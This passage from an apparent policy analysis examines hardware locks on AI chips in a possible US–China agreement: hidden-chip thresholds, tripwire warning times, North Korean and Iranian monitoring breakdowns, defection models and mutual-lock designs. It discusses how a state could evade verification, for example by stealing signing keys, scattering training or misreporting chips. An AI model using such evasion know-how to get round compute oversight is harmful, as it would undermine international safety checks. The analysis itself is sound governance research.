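Suppose the leader can use its uncovered chips for a year before the rival finds them, and that scattering them wastes 60% of their work, roughly the loss for 100 sites. Each chip then contributes:

4 × 10^14 operations a second × 0.4 × 31.6 million seconds ≈ 5 × 10^21 operations

Dividing the cap by this figure gives the number of uncovered chips that would be enough for a forbidden run. The last column shows how many would be enough after two more years of algorithmic progress at the recent rate, when training an equally good model would take a ninth of the computation.

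| Cap on a training run | Uncovered chips that reach it in a year | Share of a 15-million-chip stock | Chips needed two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 200 | 0.0013% | 22 |
| 10^25 | 2,000 | 0.013% | 220 |
| 10^26 | 20,000 | 0.13% | 2,200 |
| 10^27 | 200,000 | 1.3% | 22,000 |

Under the strictest cap, two shipping containers of hidden chips would be too many. A looser cap leaves room for more hidden chips, but only because it also allows much larger training runs on the locked chips.

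Today's gaps exceed the limit in every row of the table. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips worldwide would remain unaccounted for even after further tracing. If 72% of those are in the United States, the leader would have about 700,000, or 5% of its stock. To protect a 10^26 cap for even one year, the states would have to lock, destroy or reliably monitor about 99.9% of the leader's chips.

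A limit on total computing power can still work with many more chips uncovered. If 700,000 chips had no locks, locks on the rest would still cover 95% of the leader's stock. That would matter to a rival that mainly feared millions of AI copies doing research at once, because running that many takes a lot of chips, however the leader links them. Such a rival might compare the leader's uncovered chips with its own. Researchers attribute 1.12 million chips to Chinese owners, which equals about 7% of the leader's stock, so the leader could leave up to about 7% uncovered before it had more unrestricted computing power than its rival.

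## Locks as a warning that the leader has broken its promise

A leading state could probably get around the locks on its own chips eventually, by breaking them, making new chips without them or using chips that never had them. The locks might still be worth having as a tripwire, if the leader could not get around them on a dangerous scale without the rival noticing.

Getting caught would damage the leader's reputation. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, treats this damage as the main reason to keep an agreement under which states cannot switch off each other's chips. Patell and Guest doubt that the prospect of such damage would restrain a state close to overwhelming power. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. Other countries punish broken promises in later dealings, but a leader that had become powerful enough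 might not need those dealings. A lock used as a tripwire is therefore valuable mainly because it gives the rival time to act.

### What the rival would see

| What the leader does | What the rival could notice | When |
|---|---|---|
| Takes locked chips away to break them | The chips stop requesting licences and stop sending attestations | Within days, if chips report daily |
| Expels inspectors or covers cameras | The expulsion itself, or blank pictures | At once |
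| Orders masks without the lock | A design that differs from the approved one | When the masks reach the factory, if someone there compares them |
| Leaves separate locks off new chips | More accelerators than locks in the production records | At the next count |

The leader would struggle to hide the first two steps, but it could take them last. It would do better to spend months quietly preparing masks and stockpiling parts, and to expel the inspectors only when the new chips were ready.

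Some ways of breaking the promise might produce no warning. The leader could report good chips as factory rejects or train a model across many small sites that the agreement never covered. If it stole the rival's signing key, its locked chips could go on requesting licences from the rival as usual. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) expects whistleblower programmes to remain more effective than inspections when training is scattered, because a very scattered network would need many accomplices. It also suggests checking data centre designs for hidden rooms, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the design of nuclear plants.

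The locks therefore serve as a warning only for violations that need more computing power than the leader could obtain secretly. A leader could complete one training run of 10^26 operations in a year on about 20,000 scattered chips without touching any locked chips, but it could not hide enough chips to run millions of AI researchers.

### How much warning is enough

American arms negotiators faced the same problem with missiles. Paul Nitze, who negotiated the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, called verification effective if it would reveal any militarily significant violation in time for the other side to deny the violator the benefit, according to New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) describes a similar American standard, under which small violations are acceptable, and even large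 ones are if there is time to offset them.

For chip locks, the standard becomes a simple condition:

breakout time − detection delay ≥ response time

The left-hand side is the warning time. Suppose the leader needs six months to break out, and the rival notices after one month and needs three months to respond. The warning time is then five months, two more than the rival needs. If the breakout takes only one month, the rival learns of it just as the leader finishes. Even if the rival detected the breakout instantly, it would have only one of the three months it needs.

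If detection takes one month and the response takes three, the breakout time has to be at least four months. The table compares this minimum with the breakout times estimated earlier for new chips made without locks.

| Where the lock sits | Warning time before the leader has 100,000 unlocked chips | Warning time before it has half its locked stock |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware loaded after packaging | None | 4.5 months |
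| Separate processor or enclosure | None | 4.8 months |
| Silicon, with half-finished wafers available | 2.1 months | 7.3 months |
| Silicon, starting with blank wafers | 5.1 months | 10.3 months |

Every kind of lock gives enough warning of an attempt to rebuild half the stock. Only a lock in the silicon gives enough warning of an attempt to rebuild enough chips for a single large training run, and only if the leader has no half-finished wafers in reserve. If the rival fears the finished model rather than the chips, it gains about another month while the leader trains the model. Even with that extra month, the firmware lock would give only about ten days of warning.

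These figures depend heavily on the one-month detection delay. If the rival has nobody in the factory and first notices unlocked chips when they reach a data centre, the delay for new chips rises from one month to more than six, and the rival gets no warning.

The warning time also shrinks as the agreement ages. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models two states that have both paused AI development while their stocks of chips keep growing. If the trailing state secretly resumes work, the leader has to detect this and restart before the other catches up. Catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months a year later and 5.7 months after two years, even though the visible gap between them stays the same. A promise to detect cheating within ten months would therefore be adequate at the start but too slow after a year.

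Gan considers cheating by the state that is behind, but a leader's growing factories shorten the warning in the same way. If the leader's production doubled every nine months, the time it needs to make a million unlocked chips would fall from 26 days to 13 after nine months and to about a week after eighteen. To keep the same warning time, the states would have to limit the factories or keep improving detection.

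### What the rival could do with the time

In 1961 the strategist Fred Iklé asked "after detection—what?", and Roberts (2001) returned to the question in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection deters a state only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. He considered the reaction of world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military measures that restore the injured country to the position it would have had without an agreement, and measures that go further.

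Refusing licences is the quickest response, but it doesn't affect the leader's unlocked chips, and a leader that openly breaks its promise has already accepted the loss of its locked ones.

The rival could also press Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands to cut off parts and machines, but this would probably come too late to stop one training run.

A rival that tried to restore the balance by racing would need more time than the warning gives it. Finke notes that the fastest completed build of a frontier data centre took about four months, and that the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale site allows 12 months. The rival would also need the chips. If China's stock of 1.1 million chips doubled every nine months, it would reach about 1.6 million after five months of warning, compared with some 15 million in the United States when the agreement began.

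A rival with nuclear weapons could send more submarines to sea and move its mobile missiles within days or weeks. This would make a disarming strike harder, but it would not protect the rival's economy or computer networks. Building new submarines would take years.

Sabotage is the remaining option. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rivals can already deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to disable the project, with options ranging from covert operations that degrade a training run to physical attacks on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says large training runs could be relatively easy to sabotage, but warns that governments are slow and may not develop the methods in time.

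Three months is therefore a realistic response time only for measures that the rival has prepared in advance. The rival would need access to the leader's networks, a list of targets and a decision about when to use the measures. The leader might discover these preparations and take them as signs of a planned attack.

The rival must also be willing to carry out its threat. In Gan's model, restarting a paused AI programme is a credible response because it leaves the injured state better off than waiting does. But a strike on a nuclear-armed leader's data centres could start a war, so the leader might reasonably doubt that the rival would strike.

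### Whether a warning would invite an attack

A tripwire can reduce the pressure for early war because it lets the rival postpone the decision. In the ten-period example at the start, the rival attacked at once because its chance of winning would fall from 50% to 20% in the second period. Suppose a tripwire guarantees that the rival will learn of any breakout while its chance is still 50%. If it waits one period, it can still fight for the remaining 900 with a 50% chance of winning, which is worth 450 minus the cost of war. Fighting at once is worth 500 minus the same cost. Waiting is therefore better if the rival receives a share above 50 in the first period.

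This peace depends on the rival being ready to fight when the warning comes. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that states have been tempted to attack before when they feared losing their chance to stop a rival. American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. A rival that received an alarm would know that its chance to act was now running out, and roughly how long it had left.

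The time to spare matters as much as the warning itself. A six-month breakout gives the rival two months to investigate, complain and negotiate before it must begin its response, but a four-month breakout gives it none, so each day of talks would leave one day less for the response. A tripwire that only just meets the condition would therefore give the rival a strong reason to act on the first alarm. The leader would know this and might defend its data centres, or strike first, as soon as it saw an alarm go off.

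Hendrycks and colleagues propose reducing the danger by communicating the steps of escalation clearly, being open about data centres, and building them far from cities. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a less confident assessment. It warns that such deterrence works only if key decision-makers already believe in it, and that there is always a chance someone has missed the message. It also argues that the deterrence is likely to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will keep making AI projects harder to police. But it adds that an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of escalation, so the dangers of a tripwire must be compared with those of having no agreement.

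### When breaking the agreement would pay

Aarne and Petrie use a small model to ask when a state would keep to an agreement. Two states both restrain their AI development. Either can secretly defect, and once the other finds out, it abandons the agreement too and they race. The model has four quantities:

- Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race, compared with keeping the agreement.
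- P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both, such as a great-power war or the loss of control over AI. A catastrophe is worth 0, and so is losing.
- P(W|D) is the chance that the state which defects first wins, if there is no catastrophe.

A defector gets U(W) only if the race avoids catastrophe and it wins. Restraint is therefore stable if:

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

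Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 for the value of winning and 10% for the risk of catastrophe. They base the 10% partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5% or more. With these values, defection is worthwhile only if the defector's chance of winning is above 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or 74%. If the value of winning is 2, the threshold falls to 56%.

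| Value of winning | Limit on the defector's chance of winning, with a 5% risk of catastrophe | With a 10% risk | With a 30% risk | Risk above which defection never pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 95% | 33% |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 71% | 50% |
| 3 | 35% | 37% | 48% | 67% |

The last column follows from the inequality. The defector's chance of winning cannot exceed 1, so defection is never worthwhile if U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) is below 1, which means P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W). (Aarne and Petrie's text gives the threshold as 1/U(W), which agrees with their inequality only when U(W) is 2.) Aarne and Petrie caution against taking the case of certain victory literally, because a state certain to win could slow down and use some of its lead to make the race safer.

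A tripwire that detects defection quickly keeps the defector's chance of winning near 50% when the two states start level, because neither builds up much of a lead. In the bottom row, even a 50% chance is too high, so quick detection would not be enough.

Aarne and Petrie think that a leading state with an 80% chance of winning might still join an agreement, given plausible values. But with their own example values, staying out is worth 1.08 times as much to that state as joining (1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8). For joining to be the better choice, the risk of catastrophe would have to be above about 17%, or the agreement would have to be worth at least 8% more to the state.

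Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that treating defeat as no better than catastrophe also makes restraint look more stable than it is. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the 74% limit would fall to about 68%. The rival has to guess all these values. Restraint depends on how dangerous the leader's government believes a race to be, and that belief could change with an election.

Gan's model adds the chance that the defection goes unnoticed. In its illustrative example, a state gets 2.5 by complying, 3.2 from a secret breakout that succeeds, and 1.0 if the other state catches it in time. A 32% chance of timely detection is enough to make a breakout no better than complying. But a state that tried one anyway would succeed 68% of the time. A rival that fears for its survival would want a much better chance of catching the leader than deterrence alone requires.

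### Watching alone, or watching and locking

Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable than one in which the chips also enforce the rules, even though enforcement sounds safer. Under verification alone, the chips only report what they do, and each state relies on the threat of retaliation to deter the other from breaking the agreement.

Their reason is that a state can respond to cheating faster if its chips only report. It can turn them to the forbidden work the same day it discovers the cheating, so the cheater gains little. If the chips enforce the rules, a cheater may have spent years secretly learning to break the locks. The honest state's chips are still locked when it finds out, and it may need months to unlock them. The locks then lengthen the cheater's lead, which raises P(W|D).

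Enforcement has an advantage too, because an agreement that relies on reports alone leaves both states with huge amounts of unrestricted computing power, and its collapse could start a very fast race. Aarne and Petrie also accept that enforced rules would be better if a brief violation could bring a decisive advantage. But if verification were close to real time, that violation might have to succeed within hours, which they did not find particularly plausible in 2025.

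The argument for verification alone changes when only the leader's chips carry locks, because enforcement then delays the leader without delaying the rival's response. With reporting alone, the leader's 15 million chips could in theory complete a run of 10^26 operations in under five hours after the reports stopped. The breakout time would be close to zero, and no rival could meet the tripwire condition. Quick retaliation would not make up for this, because the rival has far fewer chips.

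Enforcement is therefore the better choice for one-sided locks. Even if the leader found a flaw that opened every lock at once, the rival would have at least as much warning as under reporting alone. But a rival that had come to rely on the locks, cut back its spying and let its other preparations lapse would be worse off than one that had never trusted them.

### Broken seals in North Korea

States have removed monitoring equipment openly before. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium facilities at Nyongbyon, and IAEA inspectors stayed there to check. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* gives the sequence that ended the freeze:

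| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2002 | The United States announces that North Korea has admitted to a uranium-enrichment programme |
| 12 December | North Korea tells the IAEA that it is lifting the freeze |
| 22 December | It begins to cut seals and disable cameras |
| 27 December | It orders the inspectors to leave |
| 11 January 2003 | Its announced withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty takes effect |
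| 12 February | The IAEA's board refers the matter to the UN Security Council |
| 9 April | The Council expresses "concern" |
| 9 October 2006 | North Korea reportedly tests a nuclear weapon |
| 14 October 2006 | The Council imposes sanctions |

The seals and cameras worked as a warning. North Korea announced the breach in advance, and the IAEA later recounted that inspectors watched officials cover the cameras and turn them to the wall. The purpose of the breach was also fairly clear, because one of the sealed sites was a pond with some 8,000 used fuel rods, which contained a significant amount of plutonium (IAEA, 2002).

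The world then had almost four years before the test. The Security Council took three and a half months just to express concern, longer than the whole response time in the example above. A tripwire must give enough warning time to be useful, but that does not guarantee that anybody will use the time.

The enrichment programme is a second warning for a chip agreement, because the seals and cameras covered the frozen plutonium facilities but not enrichment, the other route to a bomb. The notice period did not help much either. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, but by its own account North Korea had left less than three weeks after it cut the first seals. Finke recommends four months' notice for an AI agreement, but this gives the rival time only if the leader leaves the locks on until the notice period ends.

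### Removed cameras in Iran

Monitoring in Iran ended more gradually. A 2015 agreement with six world powers limited Iran's nuclear programme, and the United States withdrew from it in 2018. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that Iran dropped its commitments step by step from May 2019 and stopped honouring them altogether in February 2021. The agency's extra cameras kept running for a while. Their recordings stayed under seal in Iran, and inspectors were to get access to them if the agreement was revived.

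In June 2021, an incident at an Iranian workshop for centrifuge parts damaged some of the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) cameras and destroyed data. Iran let the agency install new cameras that December. *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2022) says the agency is not certain that the workshop produced nothing in between. A leader could just as easily blame an incident for a gap in its chips' reports.

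On 8 June 2022 the IAEA's board censured Iran over nuclear material at three undeclared sites, and around the same time Iran began removing 27 of the agency's monitoring cameras (Gambrell 2022, *Iran Pulls U.N. Nuke Cameras in Possible "Fatal Blow" to Deal*). About 40 others stayed (World Nuclear News, *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*). The IAEA warned that it could bridge a gap in monitoring of only three to four weeks. Iran let that period pass, and the agency now says it can never restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges Iran made.

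Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants until June 2025, but they could no longer monitor the workshops that made the machines for any new plant. A rival would be in the equivalent position with chips if it still received attestations from every declared data centre but no longer had anyone in the chip factories.

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, three years after the cameras came down, and the United States joined in. The timing doesn't suggest that removing the cameras triggered the attack. But the attack did end most of the remaining monitoring, as the IAEA withdrew its inspectors and Iran suspended cooperation. The agency had estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, and it could no longer say where that uranium was.

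Iran's nuclear sites came under attack again in the war that began in February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that in November 2026 inspectors still had no access to the sites bombed in 2025, and the highly enriched uranium remained unaccounted for. A rival that bombed the leader's data centres might likewise destroy many chips and lose track of the rest.

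North Korea and Iran were both much weaker than the states that objected when they removed the equipment, whereas a rival facing an AI leader would be responding to a stronger state. Both governments also blamed another party for breaking the bargain first. North Korea cited the suspension of American oil deliveries, and Iran's retreat followed the American withdrawal. An AI leader would probably offer a similar excuse, and other countries might spend much of the warning time arguing about it.

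### False alarms

Gan assumes that every finding of cheating is true. In practice, alarms would often have innocent causes, such as a cut cable, a faulty firmware update or a failure at the rival's signing centre.

Suppose the leader has a 1% chance of starting to defect in any month. Suppose also that the monitoring system raises an alarm in 95% of the months when it does and in 5% of the months when it doesn't. Over 10,000 months, the system would raise on average 95 true alarms and 495 false ones, so only 16% of its alarms would be real.

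A second, independent check with the same error rates would raise that to 78%. If the second check took another month, the warning time for a six-month breakout would fall from five months to four, still enough for a three-month response. With a four-month breakout, waiting for the second check would leave the rival only two months, too little time for that response.

The second check must not depend on the same equipment as the first. Otherwise, a third state that wanted to provoke a crisis could hack the shared network and set off several alarms at once. Licence requests and attestations, for example, may travel over the same cable, so losing both is little more evidence of a broken promise than losing one. A mismatch in factory records would be much better confirmation.

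The rival can also choose a first response that does little harm if mistaken. For example, it can refuse licences to missing chips and restore the licences after an inspection, whereas it could not undo a missile strike.

### Erosion in small steps

A leader can weaken the arrangement slowly without setting off any alarm. It might postpone an inspection on safety grounds, then ask for a larger military exemption, then deliver its factory records late. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their model leaves out behaviour like this, since the states in it either comply or defect.

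Suppose the leader removes 15,000 of its 15 million chips (0.1%) from the agreement every three months, each time with a plausible reason. A removal that small may not seem worth a crisis. After seven rounds, though, the leader has removed 105,000 chips, enough to complete a run of 10^26 operations in a month. If the rival judges each removal separately, it never has a reason to act.

The states could guard against this by agreeing in advance on limits on the total, such as the number of chips out of contact or the days of missing records in a year. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that deterrence needs clearly communicated red lines that states can monitor. Few proposals give much detail on what should happen when a state crosses one. Koopmanschap and Barten, for instance, leave open what should trigger a response to a violation and how states would settle disputes about it. The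 IAEA's limit of three to four weeks in Iran was clear, but no agreed consequence followed when it passed.

If the rival finds a small violation, the agreement might survive. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the violator could temporarily accept more intrusive inspections to rebuild trust. They also warn that the discovery of one secret data centre would raise the question of how many others exist, which even a leader with nothing more to hide would find hard to answer.

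## Mutual locks when the rival makes its own chips

A leading state may refuse to lock its chips alone. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) reports that US Vice President J.D. Vance, when asked about pausing dangerous AI development, said he did not know, because China might continue. One answer is mutual locks, with American keys on Chinese accelerators and Chinese keys on American ones.

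If China bought all its accelerators from American companies, those companies could fit the locks before shipping. But China increasingly makes its own.

### What China can make

Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million of the roughly 4 million AI processors sold in China in 2025, and Nvidia delivered 2.2 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. Deng (2026) reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* that Huawei and Cambricon were set to dominate the country's AI server market.

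Huawei is the largest Chinese designer. SMIC makes most of its new logic chips, and CXMT is the main Chinese memory company. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia will produce 5.9 million, equal to 23 million. (That is more than the 15 million used earlier for the whole American stock, because the earlier example counted every chip as one H100, and the average Nvidia chip made this year is worth almost four.)

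A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Chinese companies have only begun to make, limits Huawei's output more than anything else. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 combines several sources of memory:

| Huawei accelerator | Units in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
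| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC, another Chinese company |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of the total therefore depends on foreign memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile this year, and thinks its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it has only Chinese HBM. The supply of Chinese HBM is also uncertain. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year*, reported in late November that no Chinese company yet made HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source. Without the 240,000 accelerators that use Chinese HBM, Huawei's output would be lower by about 120,000 H100-equivalents, or 14%.

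Logic chips seem much less scarce than memory. In September 2025, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues forecast in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that SMIC's advanced lines would reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. Each Ascend 950 contains two pieces of silicon, each about 400 square millimetres. If half of those pieces work, one wafer is enough for about 35 accelerators, and SMIC could make the logic for this year's 950s in roughly two weeks. SMIC also has to make chips for phones and other products on the same lines, but it could still build up a large reserve of logic chips that lack only memory.

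SMIC also depends on foreign machines. Export controls keep it from buying EUV lithography machines, and Epoch AI does not expect Chinese replacements until after 2030. SMIC uses older machines instead, and its best mass-production process fits half as many transistors into a given area as the one TSMC will use for Nvidia's next chips.

### Locks in chips the other side designed

With mutual locks, the leader would have the same worries about Huawei's chips that the rival has about Nvidia's, such as a second key hidden in the silicon or a kept copy of the attestation keys. American inspectors would need access to SMIC's factories, and Chinese inspectors to TSMC's.

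A shared design would help, but copying one company's lock into another company's chip is hard. Aarne and Petrie point out that commercial security features are often so closely tied to a manufacturer's other systems that governments could not easily order a competitor to adopt them. A separate guarantee processor avoids much of this problem, and both countries could make one.

Other designs don't need a processor that both sides trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes recording fingerprints of all the data that enters or leaves a cluster. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya drafts a checking system that rival states could add to existing data centres while keeping their work private. Such systems could work the same way on Ascend and Nvidia clusters, but they would only reveal violations, without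 giving either state an off-switch.

China may also not want to declare its smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's computing power, though the figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. To register these chips, their Chinese owners would have to admit holding hardware that American law forbade anyone to sell them. The leader would probably have to offer an amnesty or accept a register that left out the chips it most wanted listed.

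### Which side could break out faster

Foreign governments have some power over the leader's chip supply, but they would have less over the rival's. Koopmanschap and Barten think states could halt production of new AI chips because so few companies can make them. But SMIC and CXMT are under Beijing's authority. The United States and its partners already withhold EUV machines and the best memory from China, so they cannot threaten to cut them off. They could still stop supplying parts and service for the older machines, which would hurt SMIC gradually.

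China also could not stop American production, except by putting pressure on Taiwan, which would greatly harm China itself. Since neither state could force the other to keep fitting locks, they would have to keep renegotiating which chips need them, as Aarne and Petrie note.

If both states resumed unlocked production, the leader would accumulate chips much faster. The table compares the leader's 38,000 H100-equivalents a day, from the earlier example, with Huawei's 2,400. It leaves out the wait for the first unlocked chip.

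| Unlocked H100-equivalents | Leader | Rival, using Huawei's output |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6 hours | 4 days |
| 100,000 | 2.6 days | 6 weeks |
| 1,000,000 | 26 days | 14 months |

Other Chinese designers would shorten the rival's times somewhat. A reserve of logic chips would shorten them much more if the rival had memory to go with it. Inspectors would therefore want to count HBM, but half of Huawei's accelerators this year use slower memory, so a count of HBM alone would miss them.

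The rival's fastest way to defect might be to use chips it never declared. If it hid 100,000 H100-equivalents, about 15% of the median estimate for smuggled chips, it could complete a run of 10^26 operations in a month without producing any new chips. The leader would therefore worry about chips the rival already had, while the rival would worry mainly about the leader's factories.

Mutual locks also slow down the victim's response. If the rival defected, the leader's own chips would still need Chinese signatures. Aarne and Petrie's stability model favours verification without enforcement in this situation. The leader could respond with new chips within days if its factories were ready to omit the lock, but a rival betrayed by the leader would need months. Mutual locks would therefore expose the rival more than the leader, even if the terms were the same for both.

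### Equal cuts and equal caps

Suppose, in round numbers, that the leader has 15 million H100-equivalents and the rival has 1.5 million. Epoch AI puts China's share of AI computing power since 2022 at about 10% and the American share at 72%, so the true ratio is closer to seven to one than ten to one.

The two states could each switch off the same percentage of their chips, or each accept the same absolute cap on the computing power they leave running.

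| Agreement | Leader keeps | Rival keeps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 million | 1.5 million | 10 |
| Both cut 50% | 7.5 million | 750,000 | 10 |
| Both cut 90% | 1.5 million | 150,000 | 10 |
| Both capped at 5 million | 5 million | 1.5 million | 3.3 |
| Both capped at 2 million | 2 million | 1.5 million | 1.3 |
| Both capped at 1 million | 1 million | 1 million | 1 |

Equal percentage cuts don't change the ratio between the two states. A cap of 2 million takes 13 million from the leader and nothing from the rival, which could keep growing until it reached the cap. Each state can describe the formula it prefers as equal treatment.

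A rival that feared falling further behind might accept percentage cuts, since they would at least shrink the absolute gap. But deep cuts make the leader's exemptions more dangerous. After a 90% cut, a military exemption for 1% of the leader's original stock would match everything the rival was allowed to run, so exemptions would need to shrink along with the permitted stock.

A cap on the size of a single training run, by contrast, can bind both states. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose such an agreement, with a coalition led by the United States and China. With all its chips, the rival in the example could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about two days, so a cap at that level would restrict it almost as much as it would restrict the leader. A run of 10^28 operations would take the rival more than six months and the leader only 19 days, so a cap at that level would mainly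 restrict the leader. A leader may therefore accept a low cap on training runs more easily than a low cap on its total computing power. The cap on training runs would still leave the leader with ten times as many chips as the rival for running finished models.

The states could also negotiate a ratio between ten and one. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit their battleship tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3. Many Japanese naval officers resented the smaller share, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. So states can agree on a ratio, but the one with the lower number may not accept it for long.

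### What to count

The choice of unit can matter as much as the formula. Nvidia's B300 can perform 13.5 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second, compared with 2 × 10^15 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT. If the two states allowed each other the same number of chips, an American stock of B300s would have 6.75 times the arithmetic speed of a Chinese stock of 950DTs.

Counting operations instead would let the rival run 6.75 of its chips for each B300. But memory bandwidth often determines how fast a chip can generate text, and Huawei is much closer on that measure. The B300 moves 8 terabytes a second to and from memory and the 950DT moves 4, so 6.75 Huawei chips would move 27. Under an equal cap on operations, the rival could therefore have 3.4 times as much memory bandwidth as the leader for running finished models. Huawei's less mature software would waste some of that bandwidth, and the rival would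 need far more HBM than it has today.

A limit on the number of chips in a cluster has a similar flaw. Huawei makes up for its weaker chips by linking more of them. One of its systems has 384 chips, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. A limit of 128 chips would break up Huawei's system but leave Nvidia's intact. The states would probably need to limit both operations and memory bandwidth.

### Who gains from a freeze

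A freeze that stopped both states from adding computing power would preserve the current ratio. That would help the rival only if the ratio would otherwise have shifted in the leader's favor. The table assumes that the leader's stock would otherwise double every nine months.

| Rival's stock doubles every | Ratio today | After 18 months | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 10 | 20 | 40 |
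| 9 months | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 months | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |

In the first row, the rival gains from a freeze because it stops falling behind. In the last row, the leader gains because the freeze protects a lead that was disappearing.

The present figures are closer to the first row. Nvidia is producing about 26 times as much computing power as Huawei this year, while the US stock is nearer to seven times China's. Imports and other Chinese designers narrow the difference in production but do not close it. Epoch AI also expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. On these figures, a freeze would favour China for the next few years.

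The advantage might later reverse. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in usable HBM to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows. Huawei plans to start stacking layers of logic in its accelerators in 2030, which would let it fit in more transistors without finer patterns. A rival that expected to grow faster after 2030 might want the freeze to end just as the leader began to value it. The United States can also influence the timing, because looser export controls would speed up Chinese growth and tighter ones would slow it.

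Chinese policy does not follow directly from this arithmetic. *既要防失控又不愿落后 中美AI安全治理各走各路？* (2026), an article in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, contrasts some American technology leaders' wish to slow the whole field down with China's preference for developing AI quickly while regulating it. Beijing may care more about what AI can do for its economy than about the ratio, or it may think it will catch up sooner than Epoch AI expects. It may also doubt that the United States would stop.

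### Forms of reciprocity

The most direct arrangement is an exchange of keys, in which each state must sign the other's operating licences. If one refused, the other could refuse too, and both would lose the use of their locked chips. Although both sides could make the same threat, the leader would recover faster. Suppose 5% of each side's chips had no locks and both could start making unlocked chips at once. The leader would begin with 750,000 working H100-equivalents and the rival with 75,000. After a month of production, they would have about 1.9 million and 150,000, and the leader's advantage would have grown from 10 to 1 to nearly 13 to 1. The rival would therefore be more reluctant to start a mutual shutdown, unless the agreement also restrained the leader's factories.

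Under a shared standard with separate manufacture, engineers from both countries would agree on one lock design, and each country would build it into its own chips. Neither would need the other's factories, and both could study the design freely. Aarne and Petrie suggest paying outside teams, including intelligence agencies, to try to compromise the production process. But a flaw in the common design would affect both countries, and an agency that found one might keep it secret. The standard also doesn't settle who holds the keys, so the states could combine it with a key exchange or use it only for attestation.

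Locking equal numbers of chips would work badly because it would widen the leader's advantage in unlocked chips. If a leader with 15 million H100-equivalents and a rival with 1.5 million each locked 1 million, the leader would have 14 million unlocked and the rival 500,000, so the ratio would rise from 10 to 1 to 28 to 1. The states should instead keep equal amounts unlocked. If each could keep 500,000 H100-equivalents outside the system, the leader would have to lock 14.5 million and the rival 1 million. A leader would resist this as it would any equal absolute cap, although it could still use its locked chips for permitted work.

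A staged exchange limits how much either state can lose if the other cheats. Each might lock 10% of its original stock every three months and inspect the other's work before continuing. The leader can go first without losing its advantage, because after locking 10% alone it would still have nine times as much unlocked computing power as the rival, and after locking half, five times. New chips would have to carry locks from the start. Otherwise the leader, producing 38,000 H100-equivalents a day, would add about 3.5 million unlocked ones in the first three months while locking only 1.5 million old ones.

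A staged exchange gives the rival little protection until the end. Even with nine-tenths of the old stock locked, the leader could use the remaining tenth to complete a run of 10^26 operations in two days. The early stages would mainly test whether the registers, inspections and locks worked, so a staged exchange is a sensible way to introduce a shared standard. The two states would exchange keys only after both had seen the locks work on a small part of their stock.

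### What the two governments have discussed

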